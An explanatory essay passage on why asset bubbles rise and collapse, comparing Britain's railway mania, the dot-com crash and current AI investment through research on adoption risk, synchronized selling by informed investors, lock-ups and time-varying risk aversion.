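It is debatable how much of the disappointment investors could have foreseen. Few people could have predicted the potato blight and poor harvest of 1845, or the accounting manipulation that came to light later. The large number of new schemes was easier to see. By November 1845 *The Times* was printing estimates that promoters had launched more than a thousand new railways. Nobody knew how many Parliament would authorise, but any large fraction would have meant more competition for existing lines.

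### The collapse of technology profits in 2000 and 2001

Profits also fell when the internet boom ended, and much faster. Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, measured return on equity, a company's yearly profit divided by the shareholders' stake as recorded in its accounts. For Nasdaq companies as a group, it was 9% in 1999, −3% in 2000 and about −20% in 2001. For companies on the New York and American stock exchanges, which were mostly in older industries, it fell from about 15% in the 1990s to about 10%.

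News about profits moves a share price most when investors are unsure how fast the company will grow. At a discount rate of 8%, a share that will pay a dividend of 1 next year is worth 25 if investors are certain that dividends will grow by 4% a year. If they instead think growth of 2% and growth of 6% are equally likely, the share is worth either 16.7 or 50, so its price is the average, 33.3. Uncertainty has raised the price by a third, although average expected growth is still 4%. News that rules out 6% growth then halves the price to 16.7. If investors had been certain of 4% growth, cutting their forecast to 2% would have lowered the price by only a third, from 25 to 16.7.

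On this reasoning, the Nasdaq's prices in March 2000 were not necessarily irrational. At the peak, the companies' market value was 8.55 times their book value. Pástor and Veronesi could match that ratio by assuming that Nasdaq companies would earn a return on equity 3 percentage points higher than older companies for about twenty years, with considerable uncertainty around that figure. The same assumptions produced daily price swings about as large as the real ones.

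They then put the actual collapse in profits into the model. A fall in return on equity from 9% to −3% would lead a rational investor to cut the expected long-run advantage from 3 percentage points to 0.9. The ratio of market value to book value should then have fallen from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 at the end of 2000, and it actually fell to 3.5. By this calculation, which they call only illustrative, disappointing profits could account for nearly the whole decline that year.

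Some of the lost profits probably resulted from the crash. JDS Uniphase, which made parts for fibre-optic networks, lost more than $50 billion in 2001, mostly by writing down the value of companies it had bought. Such losses reflect overpayment for those companies more than any failure of the technology. The crash of March and April 2000 also came before companies had reported most of that year's losses, so investors must have expected the losses or sold for some other reason.

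### How good news could lower prices

In the second account, prices can fall without bad news about profits. Pástor and Veronesi model an economy that runs on an old technology until someone invents a new one. Nobody can observe the new technology's average productivity gain, which may be negative. Productivity here means yearly output per unit of capital, which averages about 12% with the old technology.

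Converting the whole economy at once would be a gamble, so the economy first tries the technology on a small scale. The companies that run this trial are the "new economy", and they are too small to affect anyone's total wealth. Investors watch their results and revise their estimate of the gain. If the estimate climbs high enough, the old economy adopts the new technology too and cannot go back. The estimate has to reach

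threshold = −log(1 − κ) / A(τ) + ½ × (γ − 1) × A(τ) × σ²

Here κ is the cost of conversion, as a fraction of the economy's capital, and log is the natural logarithm. τ is the number of years left until the model ends, when people consume everything they have accumulated. γ is risk aversion, and σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, measured as a standard deviation. A(τ) is the effective number of years for which the gain would apply. It equals τ − (1 − e^(−φτ)) / φ, where φ is the speed at which productivity moves towards its average. A(τ) is shorter than τ because productivity takes time to climb to its new level.

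The first term spreads the conversion cost over the years that benefit. The second is the extra gain people require before they accept the risk of being wrong. In the baseline, conversion costs 10% of capital, risk aversion is 4 and φ is 0.3551. People decide whether to adopt the technology after eight years of trial, with 21 years left, which gives 18.2 effective years. By then, learning has reduced the uncertainty only from 4 percentage points to about 3.5. The threshold is roughly 3.9 percentage points, with 0.6 from the conversion cost and 3.3 from risk.

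During the trial, the risk that the technology will disappoint is idiosyncratic. It affects a few small companies, so an investor with a varied portfolio would hardly notice it. After adoption the risk becomes systematic, meaning that it moves with the whole economy and diversification cannot remove it. If the technology then disappoints, the new companies do badly just when everyone is poorer, so investors require a higher return to hold such shares.

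Good news therefore has two effects on the new companies' shares. It raises expected profits, which increases the price, and it makes adoption more likely, which increases the discount rate and so lowers the price. The first effect dominates early in the trial because adoption is still very unlikely, but the second can be very large near the threshold. With the baseline numbers, a share that would be worth 100 if the estimate ended just below the threshold would be worth about 20 if it ended just above, even though the company's expected profits would be almost the same.

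The gap is so large partly because, in the model, adoption brings the new companies no extra business. They already use the technology, and they do not own it. Pástor and Veronesi give the example of Amazon, an early user of the internet.

Investors' risk aversion stays at 4 throughout the model, and they never expect a crash. About 2% of the 50,000 simulated histories ended in adoption, and across all the histories investors earned the returns they had expected. The rise and fall in prices appears when we look only at technologies that the economy adopted. These had a long run of good news, followed by a rise in systematic risk that investors had thought unlikely. Their ratio of market value to book value took five years on average to fall from peak to bottom, and less than 1.7 years in 5% of cases. If this account is right, an observer in the middle of a boom could not have used it to predict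 the turn.

### The evidence from the internet and the railroads

The model's most distinctive prediction is that beta should rise steeply as adoption approaches. Beta measures how far a share or an index tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%. Pástor and Veronesi found that the Nasdaq's beta against companies on the New York and American exchanges doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. The Nasdaq's volatility rose from 11% a year in 1995 to 47% at the beginning of 2002, and that of the older exchanges rose from 8% to 21% by the end of 2002. American productivity growth then rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, as the model predicts after a large-scale adoption.

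A theory of pure mania would not obviously predict a rising beta. But the paper dates the internet's adoption to 2002 largely because beta peaked and share prices bottomed that year, so the match in timing partly results from how the date was chosen. Part of the rise in beta after March 2000 could also have come from debt, which magnifies swings in share prices.

Pástor and Veronesi also studied American railroads before the Civil War, when it was still unclear whether rail would replace canals, steamboats and wagons. Track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860, and the first railroad bridge crossed the Mississippi in 1856. They estimate that the beta of railroad shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, then dropped to about 1.0 after 1857. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares lost 58% and other shares lost 34%. They interpret this pattern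 as a sign that railroads were adopted on a large scale in about 1857.

The railroad evidence is thinner. The beta estimates use only 36 monthly returns at a time and have wide margins of error, and no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroad companies. There was also a banking panic in 1857, along with an embezzlement at a large trust company and the loss of a gold shipment at sea. Pástor and Veronesi reply that shares were already falling, and interest rates rising, several months before the panic. But rising interest rates would lower share prices whether or not a technology was about to spread.

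In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) built a daily index of share prices for 1843 to 1850 to study Britain's railway boom. They tested whether a growing probability of large-scale adoption had raised the discount rate and so caused prices to rise and then fall. They found little evidence that it had, possibly because adoption was no longer in much doubt. Britain had built about sixty railways in the decade after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, so by 1845 investors were arguing about how many more lines the country could support.

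### What happens when the adoption date is free

A more basic objection is that, with its baseline settings, Pástor and Veronesi's model produces a rise and fall in share prices only if the adoption date is fixed in advance. They derived their main results from this simplified version, in which the economy has only one chance to adopt the technology. They also solved a version in which it can adopt whenever the time is best, and reported that the two behave very similarly. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, ran the original code and found that, with those settings and flexible timing, prices rise steadily until adoption.

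The difference had been easy to miss because Pástor and Veronesi showed only the ratio of market value to book value for the second version, and that ratio rises and falls in both versions. But if a company's book value grows from 100 to 150 while the ratio drops from 3.0 to 2.4, its market value still rises from 300 to 360. In the version with free timing, the ratio falls mainly because investors expect unusually high productivity to return towards its average, and the companies' capital grows fast enough to offset the fall in the ratio.

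Gutierrez and Ready explain the result with an approximation for the price of the new companies' shares:

log price ≈ log price under immediate adoption + (expected wait / τ) × γ × A(τ)² × σ²

The expected wait is how many years investors expect to pass before the technology is adopted, with "never" counted as τ years. A long wait supports the price because it leaves less time for the technology to endanger the whole economy. Good news lowers the price through the discount rate only if it shortens the wait, and it can cause a crash only if it shortens the wait by a lot at once.

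Good news about the technology can lower prices when the date of the adoption decision is fixed. Suppose that just before the decision in the baseline, with 21 years left, good news raises the chance of adoption from 40% to 60%. The expected wait drops from 12.6 years to 8.4, and the higher discount rate lowers the price by about 27%. If adoption can happen at any time, an estimate just below the threshold means adoption will probably come a little later. If the same news brings the expected date forward by six months, the discount-rate effect is less than 4%, which better profit prospects can easily outweigh. Systematic risk still increases, but gradually over the whole trial.

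The finding holds up well when the assumptions change. Gutierrez and Ready tried sixteen combinations of conversion cost, risk aversion, the size of productivity shocks and the speed at which they fade. None produced a bubble with free timing. They got one only with extreme settings, such as risk aversion of 10 combined with profit shocks that faded by half in about six months, compared with about two years in the baseline. Even then, the bubble appeared only for technologies whose true gain was at least four standard deviations above what people had first expected. It also required volatility to drop from about 35% to 5% before prices fell, which is unlike any known technology boom.

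Pástor and Veronesi also checked whether profits rose as prices fell in the dot-com crash, a pattern that only this mechanism would produce. For the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales at the end of 1996, they compared share prices with analysts' profit forecasts for the coming year and with the profits the companies later reported. Both measures of profitability declined as prices collapsed. This is not a formal statistical test, and one-year forecasts are a rough guide to what investors expected over decades. Still, the result agrees with their own 2004 explanation of the crash, which relied on disappointing profits. The doubling of the Nasdaq's beta still suggests that technology shares had become riskier to own, but the extra risk probably did not cause the turn.

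### What AI companies' investment implies about profits

Gutierrez and Ready applied the same check to AI, tracking the combined holdings of five large AI-focused funds from October 2022 to December 2025. Share prices and profitability rose together, and both rose much more than at companies on the older exchanges. They cite survey evidence that about 70% of firms are already incorporating AI, which suggests that adoption is far enough along for the discount-rate effect to have started lowering prices. But using AI somewhere in a business is a weaker commitment than the irreversible conversion in the model, and nobody can directly measure the probability of that conversion.

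The model also fits AI companies less well than it fits Amazon in the 1990s. AI developers own their systems and charge for their use, and chip makers sell more chips when more businesses use AI. Wide adoption would bring these companies new revenue as well as new risk, so good news about the technology is even less likely to lower their share prices. A fall in AI share prices would support the adoption account only if profit forecasts were still rising when it happened.

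The first account depends on what investors and managers expect, and the industry's spending gives some indication of that. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter themselves estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to break even.

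Their calculation assumes that companies want capital in proportion to its productivity and that AI equipment wears out at 25% a year. Spending of $155 billion a year would then maintain a stock of $620 billion. Suppose productivity is suddenly multiplied by m. The companies replace the first year's wear on the old stock, enlarge it to m times its size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending over the four years is

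620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m)

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 gives an m of about 2.7. Calculated separately for each company, m ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of 15% a year on this capital and that wear takes another 25%, so each $100 has to earn $40 a year after operating costs. The enlarged stock of about $1,670 billion would have to earn roughly $670 billion a year, compared with about $250 billion before the expansion.

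None of this shows that the profits will come. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may simply reflect a bubble, as it did when companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. It may also reflect a race in which each company invests as if it will win most of the market. Britain's railway promoters could have passed a similar test in 1845, because their spending plans also implied high expected profits. Investment data measure how far expectations could fall but are of little use in predicting whether they will.

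Expectations for one company also depend on expectations for its customers. The 2027 estimate for Amazon rests partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips, and both need rapid revenue growth to meet them. Oracle forecasts total revenue of $90 billion for its 2027 financial year, a third more than the year before, while Wachter and Wachter estimate its 2027 capital spending at $105 billion. If the AI developers' revenue fell short, the companies that build for them would have to revise their forecasts.

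Revenue can fall short of expectations while growing very fast. Suppose investors value an AI developer at ten times the revenue they expect next year. Its revenue is now $10 billion and they expect it to triple, so the company is worth $300 billion. If they learn that revenue will only double, its value drops to $200 billion. The same news would have raised its value if they had expected growth of 50%. Shares can therefore fall in a year of record revenue, as railway shares did in the late 1840s despite record receipts.

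Investors could be disappointed even if AI keeps working as well as it did the year before. In one set of scenarios, Wachter and Wachter suppose that by 2028 companies see a 50% chance that AI productivity will jump again in 2029, by as much as it did the first time. In the simplest version, where companies can build as fast as they like, they invest about $1,700 billion in 2028 to prepare. If the jump does not come, they only need to replace worn-out equipment in 2029, and investment falls to about $740 billion. Companies that sell chips and build data centres would then lose more than half of these orders.

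## Why informed investors sell together

Many investors thought internet shares were too expensive long before profits collapsed. If each had sold as soon as they thought so, the boom would probably have ended earlier and more gently. One theory explains why such investors hold on and then sell within weeks of each other, which could account for the late turn and the fast decline. The theory does not depend on changes in risk aversion and applies even to investors who are indifferent to risk.

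### Why each investor waits

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows that a bubble can last among rational investors when they discover the overpricing at different times. A standard argument that bubbles cannot last assumes that investors all know when prices will collapse. If everyone knew that the collapse would come on June 30, everyone would try to sell on June 29, so it would come a day early. The same reasoning applies to June 29 and to every day before it, until there is no bubble left.

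In their model, good news justifies rising share prices for a while. Prices then rise above what the companies are worth, at a date nobody observes, but enthusiasts keep buying because they expect the growth to continue forever. Better-informed investors learn of the overpricing one after another, without knowing how many others already have. None of them can bring prices down alone, because the enthusiasts will buy whatever a few people sell. Prices collapse only when a large enough share of the informed investors has sold.

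Each informed investor waits for a while after learning of the overpricing, and the collapse comes at

date of fall = start of overpricing + (months over which awareness spreads × share that must sell) + wait

Suppose awareness of the overpricing spreads evenly among informed investors over 10 months, each investor sells 5 months after learning of it, and the price falls once 40% of them have sold. The first 40% learn within 0.4 × 10 = 4 months, so the fall comes 4 + 5 = 9 months after the overpricing begins. By then 90% of the informed investors know that the shares are too expensive; 40% have sold and 50% are still holding.

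How long an investor waits to sell depends on what she gains by staying and what she could lose. Suppose the shares return 5 percentage points a month more than safe assets while the boom lasts, and a collapse would wipe out 20% of the price. Staying another month is worthwhile if the chance of a collapse in that month is below 5/20, or 25%.

An investor who learned of the overpricing five months ago can infer that it began no more than four months before she learned, because otherwise the nine months would be over and prices would already have fallen. The collapse will therefore come within the next four months. If all the possible dates are equally likely, the chance that it will come in the next month is one in four, and she sells. A month earlier the chance was only one in five, so it made sense to hold.

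Everyone in this example acts sensibly, yet the bubble lasts five months after enough people to end it have recognized it. In the model, a bubble grows larger when awareness spreads more slowly, when the enthusiasts can absorb more shares, and when prices rise faster, because selling early then means giving up more profit. If awareness spreads slowly enough, informed investors never sell in large enough numbers to end the boom, so something else has to end it.

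The model takes the enthusiasts' optimism as given and assumes that sales don't affect the price until they reach the critical amount. In a real market, early sales would slow the price's rise and give other investors a clue. Abreu and Brunnermeier expect their main results to survive in a more realistic model with noisy prices, but they did not solve one.

### How a public signal can end the wait

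A public event can bring the collapse forward even if it contains no information about the companies, as long as investors who are waiting to sell expect each other to act on it.

With the same numbers, we can suppose that everyone who has known of the overpricing for at least two months sells when a signal arrives. If it arrives in month 7, those who learned by month 5 sell. They are 50% of the informed investors, more than the 40% needed, so prices collapse two months early. If the signal arrives in month 5, only 30% sell, and prices hold. Investors can then work out that the overpricing began less than six months ago and that the collapse is more than three months away. Even those who have just sold buy their shares back, and the boom is safer for a time than before the signal.

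A sudden drop in prices can also serve as the signal, which may be why some bad days lead to a crash and others to a rebound. Dates that everyone knows in advance don't serve as signals in the model, because investors have already allowed for them.

The theory does not identify which events will work as signals. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that traders reacted to trade figures in the 1980s and to remarks by Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan in the late 1990s. Since some piece of news comes before every crash, the theory is hard to refute. A fair test must at least check whether the supposed signal came before the selling.

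### Who sold technology shares in 2000

Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued but held them. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned in April 2000.

In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined whether other professionals behaved the same way, using the quarterly reports that 53 hedge fund managers filed with American regulators from 1998 to 2000. They picked the managers from lists that predated the study period so that the sample would not favour funds that later did well. Their technology group was the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales.

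The funds reduced their technology holdings too soon, in early 1999. In the third quarter of that year, they raised technology from 16% to 29% of their share portfolios, while its weight in the market rose from 14% to 17%. Technology shares then almost doubled by February 2000. The funds' exposure relative to the market peaked in September 1999, six months before prices did, but they still had 31% of their portfolios in technology going into the crash in March 2000, compared with 21% for the market.

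The reports omit short positions, which are bets on falling prices, so the funds might have been betting against technology overall. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked by comparing hedge funds' returns with those of technology shares. Most kinds of fund gained when technology shares beat the market, so their short positions cannot have cancelled out their holdings.

The funds timed their trades in individual technology companies better than they timed the sector as a whole. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, though twelve quarters are too few to rule out luck. The funds had no such advantage in other industries. Their record in technology makes it less likely that they held those shares out of ignorance.

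Fund managers also had reason to hold because their clients might leave if they sold, a risk the basic model leaves out. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management avoided technology and in 1999 sold nearly all its technology shares. In the last quarter of that year, investors withdrew about a quarter of the money in its Jaguar fund. Robertson announced the fund's liquidation in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall.

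The 53 managers owned only about 0.3% of American shares, so their trades cannot explain the crash. In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, Griffin, Harris and colleagues therefore studied institutions of all kinds. They combined Nasdaq's confidential records of individual trades with data on quarterly holdings, and sorted more than 500 brokerage houses by type of client. From January 1997 to March 2000, institutions made 63.6% of net purchases of technology shares. Individuals made the rest, 17.0% directly and 19.4% by putting money into mutual funds.

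Institutions' cumulative purchases peaked on March 7, 2000, two days before the technology index did. By the end of April, institutional clients had sold shares worth 0.87% of the sector's market value. Individuals bought as prices fell, especially those who used discount brokers. Mutual funds faced almost no withdrawals in those weeks, so managers who sold were acting on their own judgement.

The order of events fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory well, but the amounts sold were small. The technology index lost 31.6% between March 27 and April 28, a large fall for sales of less than 1% of the sector. Many shareholders must have lowered their estimate of a fair price without selling. Some institutions also stayed in the sector. Independent investment advisers bought heavily in the two quarters after the peak, and institutions made 36.4% of net purchases over the following year.

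The best evidence that some institutions knowingly bought overpriced shares and sold them in time comes from Griffin and colleagues, though their sample was only six companies. Each was a subsidiary whose parent had sold some of its shares to the public and kept a stake worth more at market prices than the whole parent company. Institutions bought an average of 1.5% of each subsidiary's market value between 60 and 12 days before this price gap closed, and then sold aggressively. Belief that the subsidiary's technology would bring growth cannot justify those purchases, because an investor could have bought the same stake more cheaply through the parent.

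### Insiders in the Railway Mania

Railway insiders had less success in the 1840s. Campbell and Turner used Parliament's printed lists of subscribers to new railways. Women and clergymen, whom satirists portrayed as the typical dupes, provided 1.2% of the capital, while merchants provided 30.7%. Directors of established railways contributed 15.3%, so people who knew the industry well were risking a lot of their own money.

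Promoters and directors of established railways did not choose better investments than other experienced people. The railway lines that promoters subscribed to did no better than others on their first day of trading and did worse in the long run. Directors chose somewhat more successful lines, but so did merchants and people who lived near the route.

To study when investors sold, as well as which lines they chose, Campbell and Turner also compared the Great Western Railway's shareholder registers for February 1843, 1845 and 1848. They classed people who held shares in 1843 and had sold by 1848 as gainers, and people who bought after February 1843 and still held shares in 1848 as losers. Merchants were more often gainers, while women and people with little business experience were more often losers. Railway directors had no clear advantage, though company chairmen were less likely to lose.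 The number of railway directors who owned Great Western shares fell gradually, from 47 to 40 and then to 34, so most kept their shares.

Three registers in five years are too few to show whether experienced shareholders sold in the same week, but they suggest that experience helped people avoid losses, while inside knowledge added little. Insiders were also less free to exit than a hedge fund manager, because the original subscribers to a new line remained liable for future calls. Railway shares declined slowly after 1845, as one would expect if informed investors did not all sell together.

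### Short-sale limits and expiring lock-ups

A rival explanation of the internet crash is that pessimists had been unable to sell, and that prices fell when they could. An investor who owns no shares can bet on a fall by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. If shares are hard to borrow, pessimists can only avoid buying, and the price reflects the opinions of optimists.

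In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson found several signs that internet shares were hard to borrow. A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale with the lender as a deposit, and the lender pays less interest on it when the shares are scarce. In February 2000 the average rate was 4.3% for internet shares and 5.4% for other shares.

Insiders could not sell either. When a company goes public, its founders, employees and early backers usually agree to a lock-up, a period, typically six months, in which they may not sell their shares. Internet companies sold only about a fifth of their shares when they went public, so most of the stock was locked up at first. By the summer of 2000, lock-ups on almost $300 billion of internet shares had ended.

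In the five days up to the end of a lock-up, a company's shares lost 4.1% relative to other internet shares. Insiders kept selling for at least six months afterwards. Ofek and Richardson argue that these sellers gradually overwhelmed the optimists, and that the falling prices then destroyed the optimism.

Schultz tested whether newly freed shares caused the crash by dividing internet shares into three groups on each day from March 13 to April 17, 2000. If they had, shares in companies whose lock-ups still barred insiders from selling should have fallen least. Those shares fell 61%, as did shares in companies whose lock-ups were just ending. Shares in companies whose lock-ups had ended more than about three months earlier fell 54%. The pattern was similar when Schultz compared companies in the same line of business.

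Newly freed shares in one company could still lower the price of another if investors sold shares in the other company to buy them. Schultz found little sign of this, since internet shares did no worse in months when many lock-ups ended. By his largest estimate, lock-ups account for 13 percentage points of the 58% loss. By an estimate that uses only data from before 2000, they account for about 7. Most of the loss, about 42 percentage points, is what one would expect from internet shares when the whole market fell. This does not show why the market fell, but internet lock-ups alone cannot easily explain it.

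The lock-up explanation also fits the dates poorly. Griffin and colleagues found that the number and value of expiring lock-ups rose sharply as early as August 1999, while prices were still climbing, and were slowly declining when prices peaked in March 2000.

Schultz has the stronger case on the cause of the crash. Both sides agree that the end of a lock-up lowers a company's share price, and Schultz found a loss of about 7% relative to the market over six days. His tests are weaker evidence against the last step of Ofek and Richardson's argument, that months of insider selling gradually reduce everyone else's confidence. This effect would have no fixed date, so comparing particular days or months would not reveal it. It would also be hard to distinguish from a loss of confidence for other reasons.

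The two sides also seem to disagree about who the optimists were. Ofek and Richardson blame individuals, because institutions owned only 26% of the typical internet company, compared with 40% for other companies. Griffin and colleagues found that institutions did most of the buying. Both can be right, since individuals dominated trading in small companies and institutions dominated it in large ones, which made up most of the sector's value.

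### Two newspaper warnings

A magazine article in March 2000 and a newspaper's list of railways in November 1845 may both have been signals. Each gathered facts that were mostly public already and presented them in a form that was hard to ignore.

On March 20, 2000, Jack Willoughby reported in *Burning Up*, the cover story of the financial weekly *Barron's*, that at least 51 of 207 internet companies would run out of cash within twelve months. The research firm Pegasus made the estimate from the companies' accounts for the end of 1999, assuming that they would keep earning and spending at the same rate. The estimate left out money raised since then, including $690 million at Amazon. The study drew wide attention that Monday, according to InternetNews' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention*, and The Register's *Dotcoms deny they are running out of cash* (2000) described companies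 rushing to refute it.

The article came too late to have started the selling. The Nasdaq had peaked ten days earlier, institutions had been selling for almost two weeks, and Willoughby mentioned the previous week's steep slide. The article might have set off a later wave of sales, because by March 27 the technology index was still only 8.5% below its peak. But the worst days for internet shares were April 3, 12 and 14, and investors who had been waiting for a signal would have had no reason to wait two more weeks. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates the day after the article appeared, so the two effects are hard to separate.

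The article may have had more influence on how companies raised money. Three months later, Willoughby's *Up In Smoke* quoted a venture capitalist, Jon Flint, as saying that cash and the business model had become investors' two biggest concerns since the article. Private investors now wanted companies to have enough cash for at least 15 months. By then, companies had withdrawn or postponed 14 further share sales worth $1.3 billion. However, a magazine's staff have an interest in believing that its cover stories matter, and the fall in share prices would have made investors ask about cash anyway, because an unprofitable company that could no longer sell shares was in more danger of running out.

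On November 22, 1845, *The Spectator* discussed a larger list, a summary by *The Times* and a Mr Spackman of every railway in Britain that was complete, under construction or planned. The 47 completed lines had cost £70 million. Another 118 were under construction at a cost of £67 million, and promoters had proposed 1,263 more, which would need £563 million, about eleven times the government's yearly budget. Anyone who saw that figure could conclude that most of the proposed lines would never be built, and that everyone else was concluding the same.

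But the list also came out when railway shares had been falling for weeks. On August 30, The Spectator had already quoted an attempt to add up the capital and share premiums of railway companies, which put the capital of one group of 58 at £46.5 million. Prices stayed close to their peak for more than a month afterwards. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's terms, the August warning may have come before enough investors were ready to sell. It is equally possible that few investors paid attention to such sums until prices were falling.

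The Bank of England's rate rise of October 16 is a better candidate for a signal, because it came before the long decline and everyone in the market learned of it at once. But the brief recovery that followed suggests the rate rise did not cause an immediate rush to sell.

### Anthropic's flotation as new supply

The AI company Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the proceeds at about $81 billion. Schultz counted $53.6 billion of internet shares sold to the public between April 1999 and April 2000, unadjusted for inflation. If a larger supply of shares could end a boom on its own, this offering would be a good candidate to do so.

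Most of Anthropic's stock has yet to reach the market. The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies that the offering covered only 5 to 6% of its stock. If the lock-up lasts the usual six months, its end in May 2027 could free about seventeen times as many shares as the offering did, though many holders would not sell at once.

The evidence from 2000 suggests that Anthropic's own share price might drop by several per cent around the date its lock-up expires, with little effect on other AI companies. Investors would also know the date in advance, so it should not work as a signal to sell together. But a fund that caps its AI investments might have to sell shares in chip makers or cloud companies to make room for a company of Anthropic's size. Schultz's data cannot rule out an effect on that scale, because the typical internet lock-up freed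 shares worth only $293 million.

The flotation also gave pessimists their first chance to borrow Anthropic's shares and sell them short. While so few of the shares trade, they may be difficult or expensive to borrow, and the price may mostly reflect optimists' views, as Ofek and Richardson argued of internet shares. By December 4 the shares traded about 45% above the offer price, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The share price will better reflect what investors as a whole think of the company once insiders are free to sell.

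## How losses and fear change the willingness to take risks

After a crash, investors are poorer and usually expect lower returns from shares. Either change could lead them to sell, even if their taste for risk is the same as before. Some economists believe that a crash also makes people more risk-averse. If so, investors would keep requiring higher returns even after prices had adjusted to the bad news, which could help explain why caution lasts. Researchers test for this change by offering people gambles with stated odds, such as a coin toss, because pessimism about the stock market should not affect how people value them.

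### Bank clients before and after 2008

*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) compared the answers that 666 clients of a large Italian bank gave in the summer of 2007 and again in June 2009. An interviewer asked each client to imagine a room with two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing. The client could instead leave by a service door with a smaller sum for certain. The interviewer raised that sum in steps from €100 until the client accepted.

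In 2007 the median client settled for a guaranteed €4,000 instead of a gamble worth €5,000 on average. By 2009 the median client settled for €1,500. The share of clients who wanted no risk at all in their investments rose from 16% to 43%.

Lost wealth does not explain the change well, because the size of a client's losses did not predict how much more cautious the client became. Among the 295 clients who lost nothing on their financial investments in the crash, many of whom held no risky assets, the average amount they gave up to avoid the gamble rose from €649 to €2,260. Fear of losing income does not explain the change well either, because government employees and pensioners became as cautious as everyone else.

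The average client's forecast for share returns over the next year fell from 7.3% in 2007 to 4.5% in 2009. But clients who had become gloomier about shares were not noticeably more likely to have become more risk-averse. More than a quarter of the clients who had given a forecast in 2007 refused to give one in 2009. These clients became especially unwilling to take investment risks, though they were no more cautious than others about the doors. Some of the caution about investments may therefore have come from not knowing what to expect.

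After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, clients whose answers about investment risk had become more cautious sold about two and a half times as much of their risky assets as other clients. The difference was only marginally significant, and it was weaker still when Guiso and colleagues grouped clients by their answers to the hypothetical question about the doors. That question evidently confused some people. In 2007, about a third of clients turned down guaranteed sums larger than the gamble's average value, so they appeared to like risk.

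By contrast, a survey of British brokerage customers found no change in their general attitudes to risk between September 2008 and March 2009, although they became less willing to put money into shares. Guiso and colleagues, who mention the survey, suggest that the crisis had already made the customers cautious by the first interview.

### A frightening film

To test whether fear alone could have this effect, Guiso and colleagues recruited 249 students at Northwestern University in 2011. About half watched a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel* before answering the same questions, with dollars in place of euros. On average, they gave up $672 more to avoid the gamble than students who had not seen the film, an increase of 27%. The amount rose from $2,124 to $3,256 among students who disliked horror films and hardly changed among the rest. The film did not make anyone poorer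 or contain news about the economy, so neither wealth nor expectations can explain the difference.

The film's average effect was about half as large as the change among the bank's clients. The students answered within minutes of watching it, while the clients gave their second answers nine months after Lehman's failure. The experiment makes it plausible that fear contributed to the clients' caution, but it cannot show that fear lasts for nine months.

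The comparison is also flawed because Guiso and colleagues excluded 27 students who stopped the film in its first minute, while the students who saw no film had no similar chance to drop out. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways besides seeing the film. Guiso and colleagues think this probably made the effect look smaller, because the most sensitive students had left.

### Professionals who imagined a crash

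Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, tested 162 financial professionals at a trade fair. A computer randomly showed each of them a chart of an imaginary stock market, either booming or crashing, and asked how they would invest in it. Psychologists use this technique, called priming, to bring an idea to mind and see how it affects a later decision.

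Each professional then received 200 Swiss francs and chose how much to invest in a gamble. Each franc invested had an equal chance of returning 2.50 francs or nothing, so it returned 1.25 francs on average. Those who had seen the boom invested 57.7% of their money, and those who had seen the crash invested 45.2%, or about 25 francs less. The money was real, but Cohn and colleagues paid only one participant in five.

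The gap was similar when the professionals did not know the odds, and both groups guessed similar odds. Frequent traders reacted at least as strongly as less frequent traders. The group that had seen the crash reported more fear. In a separate experiment, participants took less risk when they expected painful electric shocks than when they expected mild ones.

Cohn and colleagues did not include a group that saw neither chart, so their result could mean that a crash makes professionals timid, that a boom makes them bold, or both. If booms make people bold, falling risk aversion could help push prices up in the first place.

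### Failed replications and the crash of 2020

*Countercyclical risk aversion* (Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann) repeated the test with students and found that the charts affected neither their investments nor their fear. *On the priming of risk preferences* (Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano, 2019) reported four online experiments with 1,939 people. In the first, which closely followed the original, participants invested 52% after seeing the boom chart and 46% after seeing the crash chart. The gap was about half the original and could have been due to chance.

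Those charts had not frightened the online participants, so Alempaki and colleagues changed the task. They asked some people how a crash would affect their own lives and asked others to describe a time when they had lost money. Both versions raised fear, but neither significantly changed how much people invested. This is a bigger problem for the fear explanation than the result with the charts, because this time people were more afraid.

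Alempaki and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may have arisen because the original result was a fluke, because it exaggerated a real but small effect, or because only professionals respond this way. The online participants could win at most $5, compared with 500 francs at the trade fair, but low stakes are probably not the whole explanation, since the students in the other failed replication had €25 each to invest.

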